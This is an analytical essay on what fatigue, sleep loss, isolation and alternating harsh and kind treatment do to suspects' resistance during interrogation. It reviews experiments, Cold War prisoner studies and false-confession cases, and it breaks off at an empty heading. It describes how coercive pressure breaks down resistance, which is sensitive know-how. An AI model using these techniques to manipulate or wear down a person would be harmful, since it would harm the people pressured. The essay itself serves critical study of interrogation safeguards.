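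In the 2019 accusation experiment, where the researchers knew who was guilty, innocent students had smaller cardiovascular reactions to the threatening accusation than guilty ones, so it apparently alarmed them less. But threat affected their attention, memory and resistance about as much as it did for guilty students, and overall the innocent students resisted far more prompts to confess. There is therefore better evidence that believing innocence will protect them leads innocent people to agree to questioning than that it makes them give in quickly.

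### What students and minor misdeeds leave untested

In *False Confessions: A Study Space Analysis*, Farrugia (2025) counted 230 studies relevant to false confessions. Of these, 130 were experiments, only 11 analyzed real cases or interrogations, and few compared different types of crime or levels of severity. The repetitive-question experiments fit this pattern. Scherr and colleagues' participants were psychology students averaging about 21 years old, and 58 of the 60 were European American. They knew they were in a study, most of the items were minor, and nobody accused them of a particular crime. They were volunteers rather than detainees, and a computer asked the tedious questions, so the trade between immediate relief and later consequences can evidently shift people's answers without custody.

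Students were less willing to admit to the items that people rate as more serious. A murder charge should deter confession far more than an hour with Officer Schiller does, but a night of accusations in a police station is also far worse than questions about the feelings of the average Michiganian. Both the immediate relief from confessing and the lasting consequences are much larger in a police interrogation than in the laboratory, and we can't tell from these experiments which increases more.

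## What do fatigue and lost sleep do to resistance?

A long interrogation tires people in two ways. The questioning itself is tiring, with its hours of repetition, argument and decisions about whether to keep denying. Suspects may also have been awake too long, or be questioned when they would normally be asleep. The two can rarely be separated in case files, because twelve hours of questioning that begin in the evening produce both. A break may be enough for someone tired by the questioning, but someone who has been up all night needs sleep. A questioner can tire people with questions without controlling when they sleep.

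### Does resisting use something up?

*Self-regulatory decline* is a proposed effect in which sustained effort leaves people less able to control impulses and persist at a goal. In 2012 the psychologist Deborah Davis and Richard Leo argued that interrogation causes it. A suspect who keeps denying has to resist the urge to end the ordeal, manage fear and keep a distant goal in mind. On their account, these all draw on the same limited capacity, and many suspects arrive with little of it left because arrest tends to bring distress, discomfort and lost sleep. As that capacity runs down, suspects act more on impulse and comply more readily with the interrogator.

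If this is right, an interrogation should leave people less persistent at whatever they do next, and people who arrive already drained should give in more easily. The two experiments in *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, published in August 2025, tested both predictions.

The first experiment used the repetitive-question method, in which students weigh tedious questions now against a possible police meeting later. The researchers randomly assigned 154 students to three groups. The interrogation group faced that choice 20 times. Each student in the second group, the *yoked controls*, received the same tedious questions as a matched partner in the interrogation group, regardless of their own answers, and heard nothing about a police meeting. The third group answered only the 20 basic questions.

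Everyone then worked on ten anagrams without knowing that they had no solution. They could quit at any time, and a computer recorded how long they kept trying, up to 30 minutes. Relief at finishing the interview might have restored their persistence, so the researchers told them that another 20 questions would follow.

The second experiment asked 486 students about more serious misdeeds, including assault and vandalism. Only 230 did the anagrams after the interview; the others did them beforehand, which was meant to tire them mentally.

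| Average minutes spent on the anagrams after the interview | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogation (tedious questions and a choice) | 8.8 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Yoked controls (tedious questions only) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Basic questions only | 11.8 | 10.2 | 10.9 |

In both experiments, the averages fell in the predicted order and the linear trend across the three groups was statistically significant (p = 0.025 and p = 0.030). The researchers take this as a sign that the choice and the long questioning both contribute. But a linear trend across three evenly spaced groups of similar size depends almost entirely on the two end groups. If the yoked controls had persisted as long as either of the other groups, the slope would hardly have changed. The trend therefore provides little evidence about what long questioning does by itself.

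Comparing the groups in pairs gives weaker evidence. The interrogation group quit sooner than the basic-questions group, by 0.46 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.37 in the second, but neither difference was significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive. The correction required the smallest p-value to be below about 0.017, and in the second experiment it was 0.025. The yoked controls never differed significantly from the basic-questions group, even when the researchers pooled the two experiments.

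In the pooled data, the interrogation group quit about two minutes and twenty seconds sooner than the basic-questions group, a significant difference. It also quit about a minute and a half sooner than the yoked controls, but this difference was significant only after the researchers removed students who suspected what the study was about (p = 0.036). Because the two experiments had results in the same direction, they provide some evidence that the full interrogation procedure reduces persistence. The evidence that the choice matters is weaker, and there is no good evidence that tedious questions alone reduce persistence.

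The explanation is also uncertain. The interrogation group had a police meeting to worry about, unlike the yoked controls, and they expected to go through the same ordeal again after the anagrams. They may have sensibly saved their effort for the next round instead of using it on the anagrams.

The study found no evidence that people who arrive drained confess more readily, which is the part of the theory that matters most for interrogation. In the interrogation group, students who had already struggled with the anagrams did not make significantly more or fewer admissions than those who had not. The researchers suspect that the anagrams didn't drain anyone much because nothing depended on them, and they may be right.

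The researchers had also expected the more serious questions to have a larger effect, but the effect was slightly smaller. They suggest that the prospect of discussing serious misdeeds with a police officer mobilized students to resist, as in the two-phase account. This is a reasonable guess, but if higher stakes can either drain people or mobilize them, the theory needs to predict which will happen.

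### The dispute over ego depletion

Davis and Leo were applying a much broader idea called *ego depletion*, which holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it for one task leaves less for the next. Early experiments seemed to support this. In *Self-Control as Limited Resource*, Muraven, Tice and Baumeister (1998) found that people who had tried to control their reaction to an upsetting movie then showed less physical stamina, and that people who had suppressed forbidden thoughts gave up sooner on unsolvable anagrams, the measure the 2025 researchers also used.

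More than 200 supportive studies followed, but critics pointed out that most were small. In 2016, 23 laboratories jointly tried to reproduce the effect and found essentially nothing. Researchers who separately tried to correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results concluded that the effect wasn't real. Supporters replied that the joint study had to run entirely on computers, and so had used a largely untested procedure.

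Jarrett (2017), in *"Strongest evidence yet" for ego depletion*, describes two larger experiments that gave the idea some new support. Katie Garrison and her colleagues asked 657 students to write about a recent trip for five minutes, and told some of them to avoid the letters A and N. Those students then made more mistakes on a test of attention. In a follow-up with more than 350 students, the difference was no longer significant after the researchers removed extreme scores, as they had planned to do. The two experiments combined showed a small but significant effect.

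Kathleen Vohs, one of the theory's leading supporters, then organized a test in 36 laboratories with procedures that she and her colleagues considered more suitable. The results, published in 2021, showed a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations among about 3,500 people, which was not statistically significant. The same year, Junhua Dang and colleagues reported a significant but small effect, about 0.10 standard deviations, using a different task in 12 laboratories. The 2025 interrogation researchers cite Dang's result in support of the theory, but their own estimates are about four times as large. Either an interrogation drains people far more than a short laboratory task does, or their estimates are too high.

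These tests mostly use tasks that last minutes. People can get worse at sticking to their duties over a long day. Hengchen Dai and colleagues reported in 2015 that hospital workers skipped required handwashing more often as a twelve-hour shift went on. But a field study like this can't show that the workers were running out of self-control rather than getting busier or bored.

Researchers also dispute what changes when people give up. Inzlicht and Schmeichel (2012), in *What is ego depletion?*, proposed that using self-control temporarily shifts people's motivation and attention, without any resource running out. If a suspect has lost the motivation to resist, reminding him of the consequences of confessing might restore his resolve, but the reminder may not help if he has lost the capacity. Supporters of the resource theory have moved some way toward the motivational view. They now think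 that people cut back their effort to conserve what remains, and can still perform well if they have a strong enough reason. A murder suspect has a very strong reason to resist, so this version of the theory doesn't clearly predict that he will give in.

As of the start of 2026, brief exertion appears to have a very small effect, if any, on later self-control. Nobody has tested hours of hostile questioning on a similar scale, so the idea that interrogation wears down self-control is plausible but has weak direct support.

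### A night without sleep

The case that lost sleep weakens resistance doesn't depend on ego depletion. In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues repeatedly warned 88 students never to press Escape on the laboratory's computers, because it could destroy valuable data. About a week later, the students returned at 10 p.m. Half slept in laboratory bedrooms and half stayed awake all night under supervision. In the morning, each student read a statement about their time in the laboratory that falsely described them pressing Escape during the first visit. The researchers asked them to confirm it by typing their name, and asked again if they refused.

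| | Slept (44 students) | Awake all night (44 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 8 (18%) | 22 (50%) |
| Refused, then signed at the second | 9 of 36 (25%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Signed after either request | 17 (39%) | 30 (68%) |

Frenda and colleagues report that the *odds* of signing at the first request were 4.5 times as high without sleep, a result people often misquote. Odds are the number who signed divided by the number who refused, so they were 22/22, or 1, for the sleep-deprived students and 8/36, or 0.22, for the rested ones. The *risk ratio*, which compares the shares who signed, is 50% divided by 18%, or about 2.8. After both requests, the odds ratio is 3.4 and the risk ratio is 1.8.

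The Innocence Project's *Study Reveals Lack of Sleep Can Cause False Confessions* (2016) gives the first figure as "4.5 times more likely." If that were true, about 82% of the sleep-deprived students would have signed at the first request. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* (Krizan and Curran, 2024) gives it as "five times more likely."

Kassin and colleagues correctly link the 4.5 to the students' own ratings of how sleepy they were, because the sleep-deprivation paper reports that number twice. The odds of signing were 4.5 times as high among sleep-deprived students, and also 4.5 times as high among students who rated their sleepiness at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, whichever group they were in. Both estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.7 to 11.8 for sleep deprivation and 1.5 to 13.5 for sleepiness.

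Among students who refused the first request, 25% of the rested and 36% of the sleep-deprived signed when asked again. That gap is much smaller than the one at the first request, and with so few students it could easily be chance. Most of the visible effect of lost sleep therefore appeared at the first request. After refusing once, the sleep-deprived students didn't clearly wear down faster than the rested ones, although those most affected by sleep loss may already have signed.

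Impulsive thinking may partly explain why sleep mattered in Frenda and colleagues' study. In the first session, the students solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers, such as finding the price of a ball if a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more. (The answer is five cents, though ten comes to mind first.) Losing sleep had a bigger effect on whether students signed if they tended to give the tempting answers. Mood doesn't seem to explain the effect, since students who signed and students who refused reported similar feelings. Failure to read the statement doesn't seem to explain it either, because only two students failed a reading check and removing them didn't change the results.

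The conditions in the experiment were quite different from those in a police station. Nobody interrogated the students, who didn't know what would happen if they signed and may have thought it hardly mattered. None of them had to describe how they had pressed the key. The researchers also assigned students to conditions by night rather than strictly at random, though the students chose their nights without knowing which ones would involve sleep. Some evidently had preferences, since one student assigned to sleep left because he or she had wanted to stay up and study for an exam.

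The researchers tested only innocent people, so the experiment can't show whether lost sleep makes confessions less reliable overall. Lost sleep may also increase true confessions.

Expert opinion is firmer than this evidence. In a survey that Kassin and colleagues cite, 98% of confession experts agreed that sleep deprivation lowers resistance to influence and impairs complex decisions. Much of their confidence presumably comes from the many general studies of sleep loss, which show that it worsens attention, weakens impulse control and increases suggestibility. Those studies make Frenda and colleagues' result more plausible, but Krizan and Curran still describe the experimental evidence on false confessions as preliminary.

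### Giving in without telling more

Lost sleep could lead to either kind of false confession that police pressure produces. Krizan and Curran suggest that tired suspects may comply because they badly want to rest and repeated questioning prevents it. Sleep loss also impairs working memory and the sense of time. If the police claim to have DNA evidence, an exhausted suspect may find it harder to trust his own memory and may come to believe he is guilty. Frenda and colleagues did not measure whether the students believed the statements they signed, so their results fit both explanations.

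However, tired people don't become more forthcoming in general. In an experiment described in *ISU study* (Hanson, 2021), Krizan's team at Iowa State University interviewed about 140 volunteers, half of whom had lost up to eight hours of sleep over two days. When they disclosed a crime, the sleep-deprived volunteers gave about 7% less critical information, and their own reports suggested that they were less motivated to search their memories.

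This result is compatible with the signing experiment because the two tasks take different amounts of effort. Sleep-deprived people tend to prefer whatever is less demanding. They may type their name to sign a statement that someone else wrote, because that ends the conversation, but still provide little information of their own, because giving a full account of a crime would prolong it. Depriving people of sleep is therefore a poor way to learn what they know, even if it makes them easier to push into agreement.

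### Questioning at the wrong hour

People can be tired without missing a night's sleep. The "owls" who admitted to more misdeeds in the experiment by Scherr and colleagues were questioned at 7:30 in the morning, a bad hour for them. The researchers had wanted to hold sessions earlier in the morning and later at night, but the ethics board refused. Police sometimes question people at more extreme hours. Between five and six in the morning, after eleven hours of interrogation, Danial Williams, one of the sailors known as the Norfolk Four, falsely confessed to a murder.

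Scherr and colleagues found no sign that the effect was limited to trivial misdeeds. In the morning sessions, night owls admitted to an average of 6.8 of the more serious items, compared with 3.5 for early risers. Part of that gap may come from what the students had actually done, since night owls tend to be more impulsive and less conscientious. It is better to compare night owls tested at different hours, because the researchers assigned the hours at random.

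Admissions rose in the second half of the interview, but the rise was not significantly steeper for students questioned at a bad time of day. The experiment was small and could have missed a difference. As in the Escape-key experiment, the evidence better supports the idea that sleepy people start with less resistance than the idea that they lose it faster. Even a brief conversation at a bad time of day could therefore be risky.

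Police often question people who are short of sleep. Krizan and Curran cite surveys and diary studies in which almost 20% of investigative interviews took place at night. They also note that people who have more contact with the police tend to sleep worse, so some suspects are short of sleep before questioning starts. Frenda and colleagues propose that interrogators ask suspects to rate their sleepiness. A high rating is a useful warning, but tired people can't always tell how impaired they are, so a low rating doesn't show that a suspect is fit for questioning.

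### How much lost sleep is too much?

In March 2026 Krizan, Breanna Curran and Leo published a synthesis of the research on sleep and legal statements. They argue that lost sleep makes memories less reliable, makes pressure feel worse and impairs reasoning about consequences, and that each of these effects grows with the amount of sleep lost. Neuroscience News' *Exhaustion Loophole* sets out the three benchmarks they propose for judges and investigators:

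| Proposed level of impairment | Time without any sleep | Or four hours' sleep a night for |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 24 hours | 2 days |
| High | 48 hours | 4 days |
| Extreme | 72 hours | 1 week |

Krizan compares the lowest level to being over the legal alcohol limit for driving in most American states. The students in Frenda's experiment who stayed up all night were probably close to this level, so the evidence for it includes at least one confession experiment. The evidence for the higher levels comes from more general research, since ethics boards are unlikely to approve keeping volunteers awake for three days and then accusing them of wrongdoing.

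Some of the reasoning is loose. Krizan supports the 48-hour benchmark by noting that it is longer than the 36 hours the Supreme Court called inherently coercive in *Ashcraft*. But Ashcraft was questioned continuously for those 36 hours, which is much worse than just being awake that long. Krizan also associates the extreme level with the onset of psychosis. That seems too strong for a week of four-hour nights, which some new parents and medical trainees get through exhausted but without becoming psychotic.

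The right-hand column is still the most useful part of the proposal because it covers sleep cut short for several nights in a row, which can badly impair people even if they never stay up all night. An investigator who asks only whether a suspect slept last night would miss this. Krizan notes that American courts have no firm standard for this kind of sleep loss when the questioning comes in bouts, and that they rarely exclude a confession just because the suspect was short of sleep.

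### Eight hours in every 24

England and Wales instead set a fixed minimum of eight continuous hours of rest in any 24, under Code C, which governs police detention under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The rest must be free from questioning, travel or other interruption by the investigation. It should normally come at night, or at another time that takes account of when the suspect last slept. Police may delay or interrupt it in limited circumstances, for example if waiting would put people at risk of harm. The code also calls for meal breaks and for short refreshment breaks about every two hours, which should help with tiredness from the questioning itself.

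The Escape-key experiment suggests that a night's sleep gives valuable but limited protection. At the first request, 18% of the rested students signed, compared with 50% of the students kept awake. By the end of the second request, 39% of the rested students had signed.

The rule also guarantees time to rest rather than sleep, and a suspect may have been awake for many hours before the police arrested him. Suppose a man gets up at 7 a.m. and the police arrest him at 11 p.m. They could question him on and off until 3 p.m. the next day, then let him rest until 11 p.m., and he would still have had his eight hours in 24. He would have been awake for 32 hours when his rest began. The provision about when he last slept should prevent this, but only if an officer asks him and acts on the answer.

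## What does isolation do to a person under pressure?

Even a well-rested suspect may have nobody to talk to except the police. Isolation can take away company that makes the ordeal easier to bear, outside information for checking what the questioner says, and an ally who would back a refusal. Prisoners often lose all three at once, but not always. A newspaper gives a prisoner information but no company, and a prisoner in a crowded cell may still have no ally.

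Much of the evidence on long isolation comes from people held by the Soviet Union, China and North Korea in the 1940s and 1950s. Their captivity lasted months or years, and their captors often wanted them to change their politics as well as confess. Many also went hungry, lost sleep and feared execution, so these cases can't clearly show what isolation did by itself.

### Comfort

In a 2015 experiment by Roberts, Klatzkin and Mechlin, social support reduced volunteers' physical stress responses and sensitivity to pain when they put a hand in very cold water. A companion might likewise make a suspect less desperate for relief. But nobody was pressing the volunteers to give up a position, and in Yang's experiments, making the immediate outcome more or less desirable did not significantly change students' answers.

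Weeks without company can leave prisoners eager to talk, even to their interrogators. Hinkle and Wolff (1956), in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"*, drew on examinations of recently released prisoners, some of whom doctors followed for months. The Soviet state police usually isolated important suspects for a time. A typical newcomer was bewildered at first, then anxious and restless, and after four to six weeks was often dejected and docile. By then the wish to talk to anyone about anything had become "a gnawing appetite." Many prisoners said they looked forward to interrogations and tried to prolong them.

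Someone who has been alone for a month may want the questioner to stay, and may give in to keep his goodwill. The motive is nearly the opposite in a police station, where a suspect may confess to make the questioning stop.

Farber, Harlow and West (1957) offered an explanation in *Brainwashing, Conditioning, and DDD (Debility, Dependency, and Dread)*. Debility is weakness from hunger, fatigue and illness, dependency is reliance on the captor for basic needs, and dread is chronic fear. Isolation adds to dependency because the captor becomes the only source of conversation. They suggest that even threats can be rewarding to someone so deprived, because a threat is still speech. They based this theory mostly on laboratory research on learning and did not test it on prisoners.

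People vary a great deal in how they cope with isolation. Hinkle and Wolff report that some prisoners became demoralized within days while others kept their self-control for months. Those isolated for a second time almost always tolerated it better and for longer. Perhaps they knew what to expect, in which case uncertainty does some of the damage that we might otherwise put down to loneliness. (Loneliness doesn't require a cell, and researchers have also looked for it among heavy chatbot users.)

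### Outside information

The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American prisoners of war as they came home from Korea in 1953. In *Brainwashing*, Schein (1960) describes camps where the libraries held only pro-Communist literature and the captors passed on mail only if it was innocuous or contained bad news. Prisoners couldn't safely ask one another for advice, because anyone might be an informer. Schein argues that this impaired their judgment, and that much of their collaboration was unwitting or came from poor foresight. A man might sign a peace petition without seeing how his captors would use it.

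Such a man has complied, but his resolve has not necessarily weakened. He may never have recognized the petition as something to refuse.

Longer isolation can also change what people believe. According to Hinkle and Wolff, some people in Chinese detention prisons went as long as four years without any information that contradicted the official account. Even the most skeptical came away with some distorted beliefs. After their release, they talked to friends, read back copies of magazines and compared what they had heard in prison with the American press. Within months, most had returned to roughly their earlier beliefs.

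This recovery suggests that the lack of information had helped keep the beliefs in place. But release also ended the threat of punishment and reunited people with their families, so we can't tell how much of the recovery came from the magazines.

Very little information may be enough to help an isolated person. Anyone who knew that polygraphs make mistakes could have told Peter Reilly so in one sentence, but he was alone with people who said the opposite.

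### An ally

The best evidence on how an ally affects conformity comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one other person in the room answered correctly, they went along about a quarter as often.

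In other versions, the participant lost the ally partway through. Conformity rose sharply if the ally joined the majority, but much less if he left the room, so his support had some effect even after he was gone. Conformity also fell when the dissenter gave an answer that was even more wrong than the majority's. That dissenter gave no useful information about the lines, which suggests that an ally helps partly by showing that disagreement is possible.

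Asch's participants made easy judgments among strangers, with no punishment for dissent. Against a unanimous majority, they gave the right answer about two thirds of the time, and around a quarter of them never went along with it. Schein cites this work to support the claim that a unanimous group is "virtually impossible to resist psychologically," which is too strong.

In the Korean camps, the Chinese separated officers from their men, removed anyone who emerged as a leader and relied heavily on informers. Prisoners lived in crowded compounds but trusted each other less and increasingly kept to themselves. Schein considers this loss of trust the most important result of the program and the main source of the captors' control.

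Chinese political prisons often put a newcomer in a cell with about eight others, most of whom said they had already reformed. He was never alone, but none of his cellmates would agree with him. They criticized him from morning to night and rejected every claim of innocence.

Hinkle and Wolff note that some cellmates privately sympathized with the prisoner and tried to help him by persuading him to conform. Their sympathy gave him some comfort, but he still had no ally in resisting. A kind companion who thinks giving in is sensible may weaken a person's resolve more than a hostile one would.

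### How many gave in, and how many changed their minds?

The American government was alarmed when captured airmen confessed to waging germ warfare in Korea, and it paid for much of the research that followed. *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (Biderman, 1957) reports on 235 returned Air Force men, about half of whom had faced attempts to extract false confessions. At least one other man died during such an attempt.

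Biderman placed the men's responses on a scale, from refusing to talk at all to sincerely believing in their own guilt, rather than dividing the men into those who confessed and those who held out. Men in between wrote a confession but wouldn't sign it, filled it with obvious contradictions, bargained over the wording, or alternated between confessing and retracting. Nearly everyone who faced a persistent effort ended up somewhere in the middle. One could truthfully say that they all resisted or that they all complied, depending on where one drew the line.

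| Study | People | Compliance | Change of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman | 235 returned Air Force men, about half of them pressed to confess falsely | Mixed with resistance in nearly all who faced persistent pressure | None reached the far end of the scale |
| Hinkle and Wolff | 78 aviators interrogated over alleged war crimes | 38 confessed (49%) | Not counted separately |
| Farber and colleagues, citing Julius Segal | American army prisoners in Korea | 15% "cooperated unduly" | 21 Americans stayed behind, perhaps not all of them converts |
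| Schein | American prisoners of war in Korea | 10% to 70%, depending on the definition | Virtually none |

Farber and colleagues write that if every prisoner had a duty to resist actively, 95% failed in it, a figure even higher than the 70%. We therefore can't learn much from a statement that "15% collaborated" or "95% collaborated" until we know what counted as collaboration.

Few prisoners changed their beliefs, by any definition. The 21 who stayed were about half a percent of the Americans who survived captivity. According to Hinkle and Wolff, few of them had any real interest in Communism. Most had informed on or collaborated against fellow prisoners and feared being charged if they went home.

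Air Force researchers found no correlation between resistance and rank, education, religion, length of service or region of origin. Resistance was also not directly related to the amount of physical force used. Some men held out through months of brutality, and others gave in almost at once, though they were hardly threatened.

Biderman adds that attempts involving violence were particularly likely to fail completely. Violence may stiffen resolve, but the attempts may have been failing before the violence began, since Hinkle and Wolff say that stubborn prisoners exasperated their interrogators into brutality.

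How long a prisoner held out is also a poor measure of his resolve. One attempt to get a confession lasted two years. Biderman explains that interrogators rarely said what they wanted the prisoner to admit, so some men failed to comply because they couldn't work out what the interrogators wanted.

### Civilians and "thought reform"

The cases that looked most like conversion involved Western civilians in China who went through *thought reform*, the Chinese government's program of confession and re-education. The government aimed the program mainly at its own people, and Schein estimates that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full version in prison. Some crossed into Hong Kong praising their captors and insisting that they themselves had been spies, though there was no evidence of this.

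Two books from 1961 examine such people. Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, draws on interviews with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. He divides the Westerners into the obviously confused, apparent converts and apparent resisters. The word "apparent" is sensible, since what people say as they cross a border may not last. Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, interviewed 15 American civilians and gathered information on them three to five years after their imprisonment. They chose people who had either been influenced by the full program or resisted it, so their sample can't show how often the program worked.

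Hinkle and Wolff found that, before their arrest, the supposedly brainwashed prisoners typically had few friends or commitments in their home countries, spoke fluent Chinese, sympathized with people they saw as oppressed and were already attracted to socialist ideas. They had also chosen to stay in China after the revolution. On this account, years of pressure strengthened leanings the prisoners already had.

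That may be right, but testing it requires comparing the prisoners who converted with those who went through the same treatment and didn't. Many Westerners who chose to stay in revolutionary China presumably spoke Chinese and sympathized somewhat with the revolution, whether or not they later changed their beliefs in prison.

### After release

Most of the changes faded. Hinkle and Wolff report that converts typically lost their new attitudes within weeks of leaving the Communist environment, although the most publicized cases stayed openly pro-Communist for up to several months. A small proportion seemed changed for much longer, or even permanently. Schein similarly describes several former prisoners who later wondered how they could have believed what they had said, others who went back and forth, and a few who continued to believe that they were guilty and that the Chinese had treated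 them leniently.

Farber and colleagues propose that the prisoners' old attitudes had never gone away. In their account, loyalty and courage depend partly on familiar surroundings, so the old responses came back when the prisoners returned home. A simpler explanation is that many prisoners had only been complying, and stopped when it was safe.

The reports of recovery are also harder to trust because these people were returning to the United States and other Western countries at the height of the Cold War. *Spotlight on History*, an article on the psychology of interrogation, describes how fear of Communism affected research and its funding. It also notes that many returning prisoners of war were accused of collaboration, and some received long prison sentences. Returnees therefore had good reasons to hide any remaining Communist beliefs, and to emphasize coercion if they had collaborated.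 Part of their apparent return to normal may have been compliance with what people at home expected.

### Objections to "brainwashing"

The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English as a translation of a Chinese colloquialism. People soon used it for almost anything. Lifton recalls a prominent American visitor to Moscow who claimed the Russians were "brainwashing" expectant mothers to prepare them for natural childbirth.

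The researchers who studied the prisoners disputed the idea of a mysterious and irresistible technique. They found nothing in the methods that police and inquisitors hadn't used before. Hinkle and Wolff found that Soviet police training included no formal instruction in psychology and that the instructors despised the subject, which counts against a popular theory that the interrogators had adapted the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov's experiments on dogs. The methods also produced few converts, and Schein doubted that these and some propaganda, obtained with tremendous effort, made brainwashing a dangerous weapon.

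Biderman thought much of the mystery around "brainwashing" came from confusing confession with belief. People asked how many airmen had been brainwashed when they meant how many had confessed, and most of the airmen who confessed hadn't been persuaded of anything.

None of this shows that the pressure was weak, since about half of the 78 aviators confessed to something they knew was false. Lifton rejects the idea that thought reform was all-powerful but still calls it one of the most powerful efforts at manipulation ever undertaken, mostly because of its effects on Chinese people. Schein's evidence suggests that its effects in China were uneven, as defectors said that many groups took part without conviction.

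It is harder to settle whether such influence depends on physical control. Langone notes in *Deception, Dependency, and Dread* that Lifton found thought reform in Chinese universities working without physical debilitation. Langone sees this as the better model for cults, which usually can't lock anyone up. But a school can control students without physically weakening them. Hinkle and Wolff describe Communist training schools that cut students off from the rest of society and filled their every waking moment, and where students who did badly sometimes disappeared.

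Hinkle and Wolff go further than Langone. They conclude that the most effective features of the Communist procedures would have worked "even in the absence of control." Their examples are captors who seemed selfless and idealistic, and evidence plausible enough that prisoners tentatively accepted it. This would matter a great deal for a questioner with no power to detain anyone. Their conclusion is an impression rather than a measurement, though, because every prisoner they describe had also experienced the control.

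### Six suspects in Iceland

In 1974 two unrelated men, Gudmundur Einarsson and Geirfinnur Einarsson, disappeared in Iceland. Nobody ever found their bodies. The police came to believe that a group of young people had killed both men. Six suspects eventually gave incriminating statements, and five came to distrust their own memories, in some cases for years.

The police held the six suspects in solitary confinement, four of them for more than 400 days and at least two for more than 600. The suspects could talk to their interrogators and guards but had little contact with anyone who might have contradicted the police account. Some also lost sleep and took sedatives.

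Iceland's courts convicted five men over the disappearances, and convicted the sixth suspect, Erla Bolladóttir, of perjury for implicating innocent people. In 2018 the Supreme Court acquitted the five men, but the acquittal did not cover Bolladóttir's conviction.

The suspects' hundreds of days in solitary confinement can't explain their early statements, although the case is often cited as an example of what such confinement can do. Bolladóttir gave her first statement about a week after her arrest, and others incriminated themselves within weeks, before most of that time alone. The confinement may better explain why the false beliefs lasted, since for a long time the suspects had hardly anyone to check them against.

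In the same case, after suspects falsely implicated four other men, the police held those men in solitary confinement for about three months each. None of them confessed. Isolation evidently isn't enough by itself to make everyone give in, although the police may have questioned these men differently from the suspects who implicated them.

### Lawyers and appropriate adults

Legal systems can restore a suspect's contact with other people by bringing someone else into the room. A lawyer can tell the suspect what the evidence means and whether the police must release them, and can support a decision to stay silent. England and Wales also require an *appropriate adult* when police question a child or a vulnerable adult. The appropriate adult, who may be a parent, a social worker or a trained volunteer, supports the suspect, helps with communication and watches whether the police behave fairly,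 but doesn't give legal advice.

Kassin and colleagues want American law to require a defense lawyer whenever police interrogate young people or vulnerable adults, and an appropriate adult where needed. A lawyer the suspect can decline won't protect the many innocent people who waive their rights.

The evidence that these protections work is encouraging but limited. In a 1998 study of 160 suspects at two London police stations, Pearse and colleagues found that those with a legal adviser were much less likely to confess. But suspects who ask for a lawyer may have been less inclined to confess anyway. Even if lawyers did prevent confessions, the study couldn't show how many would have been false, and a lawyer who advises everyone to stay silent prevents true confessions too.

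Medford, Gudjonsson and Pearse reported in 2003 that appropriate adults contributed little to the interviews they attended. But when one was present, interviews of adult suspects tended to involve less pressure, and lawyers tended to be more active. The police may behave better with a witness in the room, even a quiet one. The study compared interviews of different suspects, however, and was not an experiment.

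Parents are a less certain protection, and Kassin and colleagues leave open what protective role they play, "if any." In the Central Park jogger case, Antron McCray's father urged him to tell the police what they wanted to hear. Similarly, the sympathetic cellmates in China cared about the newcomer and advised him to give in.

Even a lawyer may not act as an ally. In 1988, police in Cardiff questioned Stephen Miller about a murder for roughly 13 hours over five days. He denied it about 300 times before making admissions, and his solicitor sat through most of the questioning without objecting when officers shouted at Miller. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 1992 and criticized the solicitor as well as the police.

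## Does alternating harshness with kindness produce compliance?

In the good cop, bad cop routine, one officer shouts and threatens, and then a calmer one offers coffee and sympathy, so a suspect who has no ally may think he has found one. In *Two for the seesaw*, Dolinski (2011) retells the Polish writer Herling-Grudziński's account of a Soviet version, in which one interrogator tortured the prisoner and the next asked kindly about his health. Prisoners who had refused to confess would then usually incriminate themselves and their closest friends. The routine owes much of its reputation to stories like this, but they can't show that the kindness mattered, because the torture alone may have been enough.

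If alternation does work, there are at least three possible reasons. The kind officer may seem kinder next to a brutal one. The sudden relief may leave the suspect briefly unable to think. Or unpredictable kindness may make the suspect attached to the person who gives it.

| Explanation | How long the effect should last | Whose requests should benefit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | While the person compares the two | The kinder questioner's | Interrogators and bill collectors at work; negotiation experiments |
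| Relief | Probably minutes at most | Anyone's | Small requests to strangers and students |
| Attachment | Weeks or longer | Only the person who gives the kindness | Women who had left abusive partners |

### Contrast

Robert Sutton, a Stanford professor quoted in the Program on Negotiation's *The Good Cop, Bad Cop Negotiation Strategy*, writes that the contrast makes the good cop's carrots seem "even sweeter" and the bad cop's sticks "even harsher." His evidence comes partly from *Emotional Contrast Strategies as Means of Social Influence* (Rafaeli and Sutton, 1991), a field study of criminal interrogators and bill collectors. Rafaeli and Sutton found that one person can play both parts, and that the harsh figure can be someone the target has only heard about.

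This is the only work on contrast here that involved real interrogators. It describes what they did but has no comparison group of similar suspects whom the police questioned differently, so it can't show how many confessions the contrast produced.

The experiments are about bargaining. Brodt and Tuchinsky (2000), in *Working Together but in Opposition*, studied good cop, bad cop as a tactic for negotiating teams. A later laboratory experiment, *The Good-Cop and Bad-Cop Negotiation Approach* (2020), found that splitting the roles can affect both how much value a deal creates and how the teams divide it. These findings may not apply to interrogation, because negotiators expect to make concessions, unlike a suspect determined to deny a murder.

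Harshness can also backfire. Jang's *Tactical Anger* notes that in a series of experiments, negotiators who received programmed angry messages conceded more. But when two people negotiated live, expressing anger generally reduced trust and made them carry out the deal less well, so the angry negotiators ended up with less. Someone who plays both the harsh and the kind role may therefore lose the trust that the kind role depends on.

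### Relief after fear

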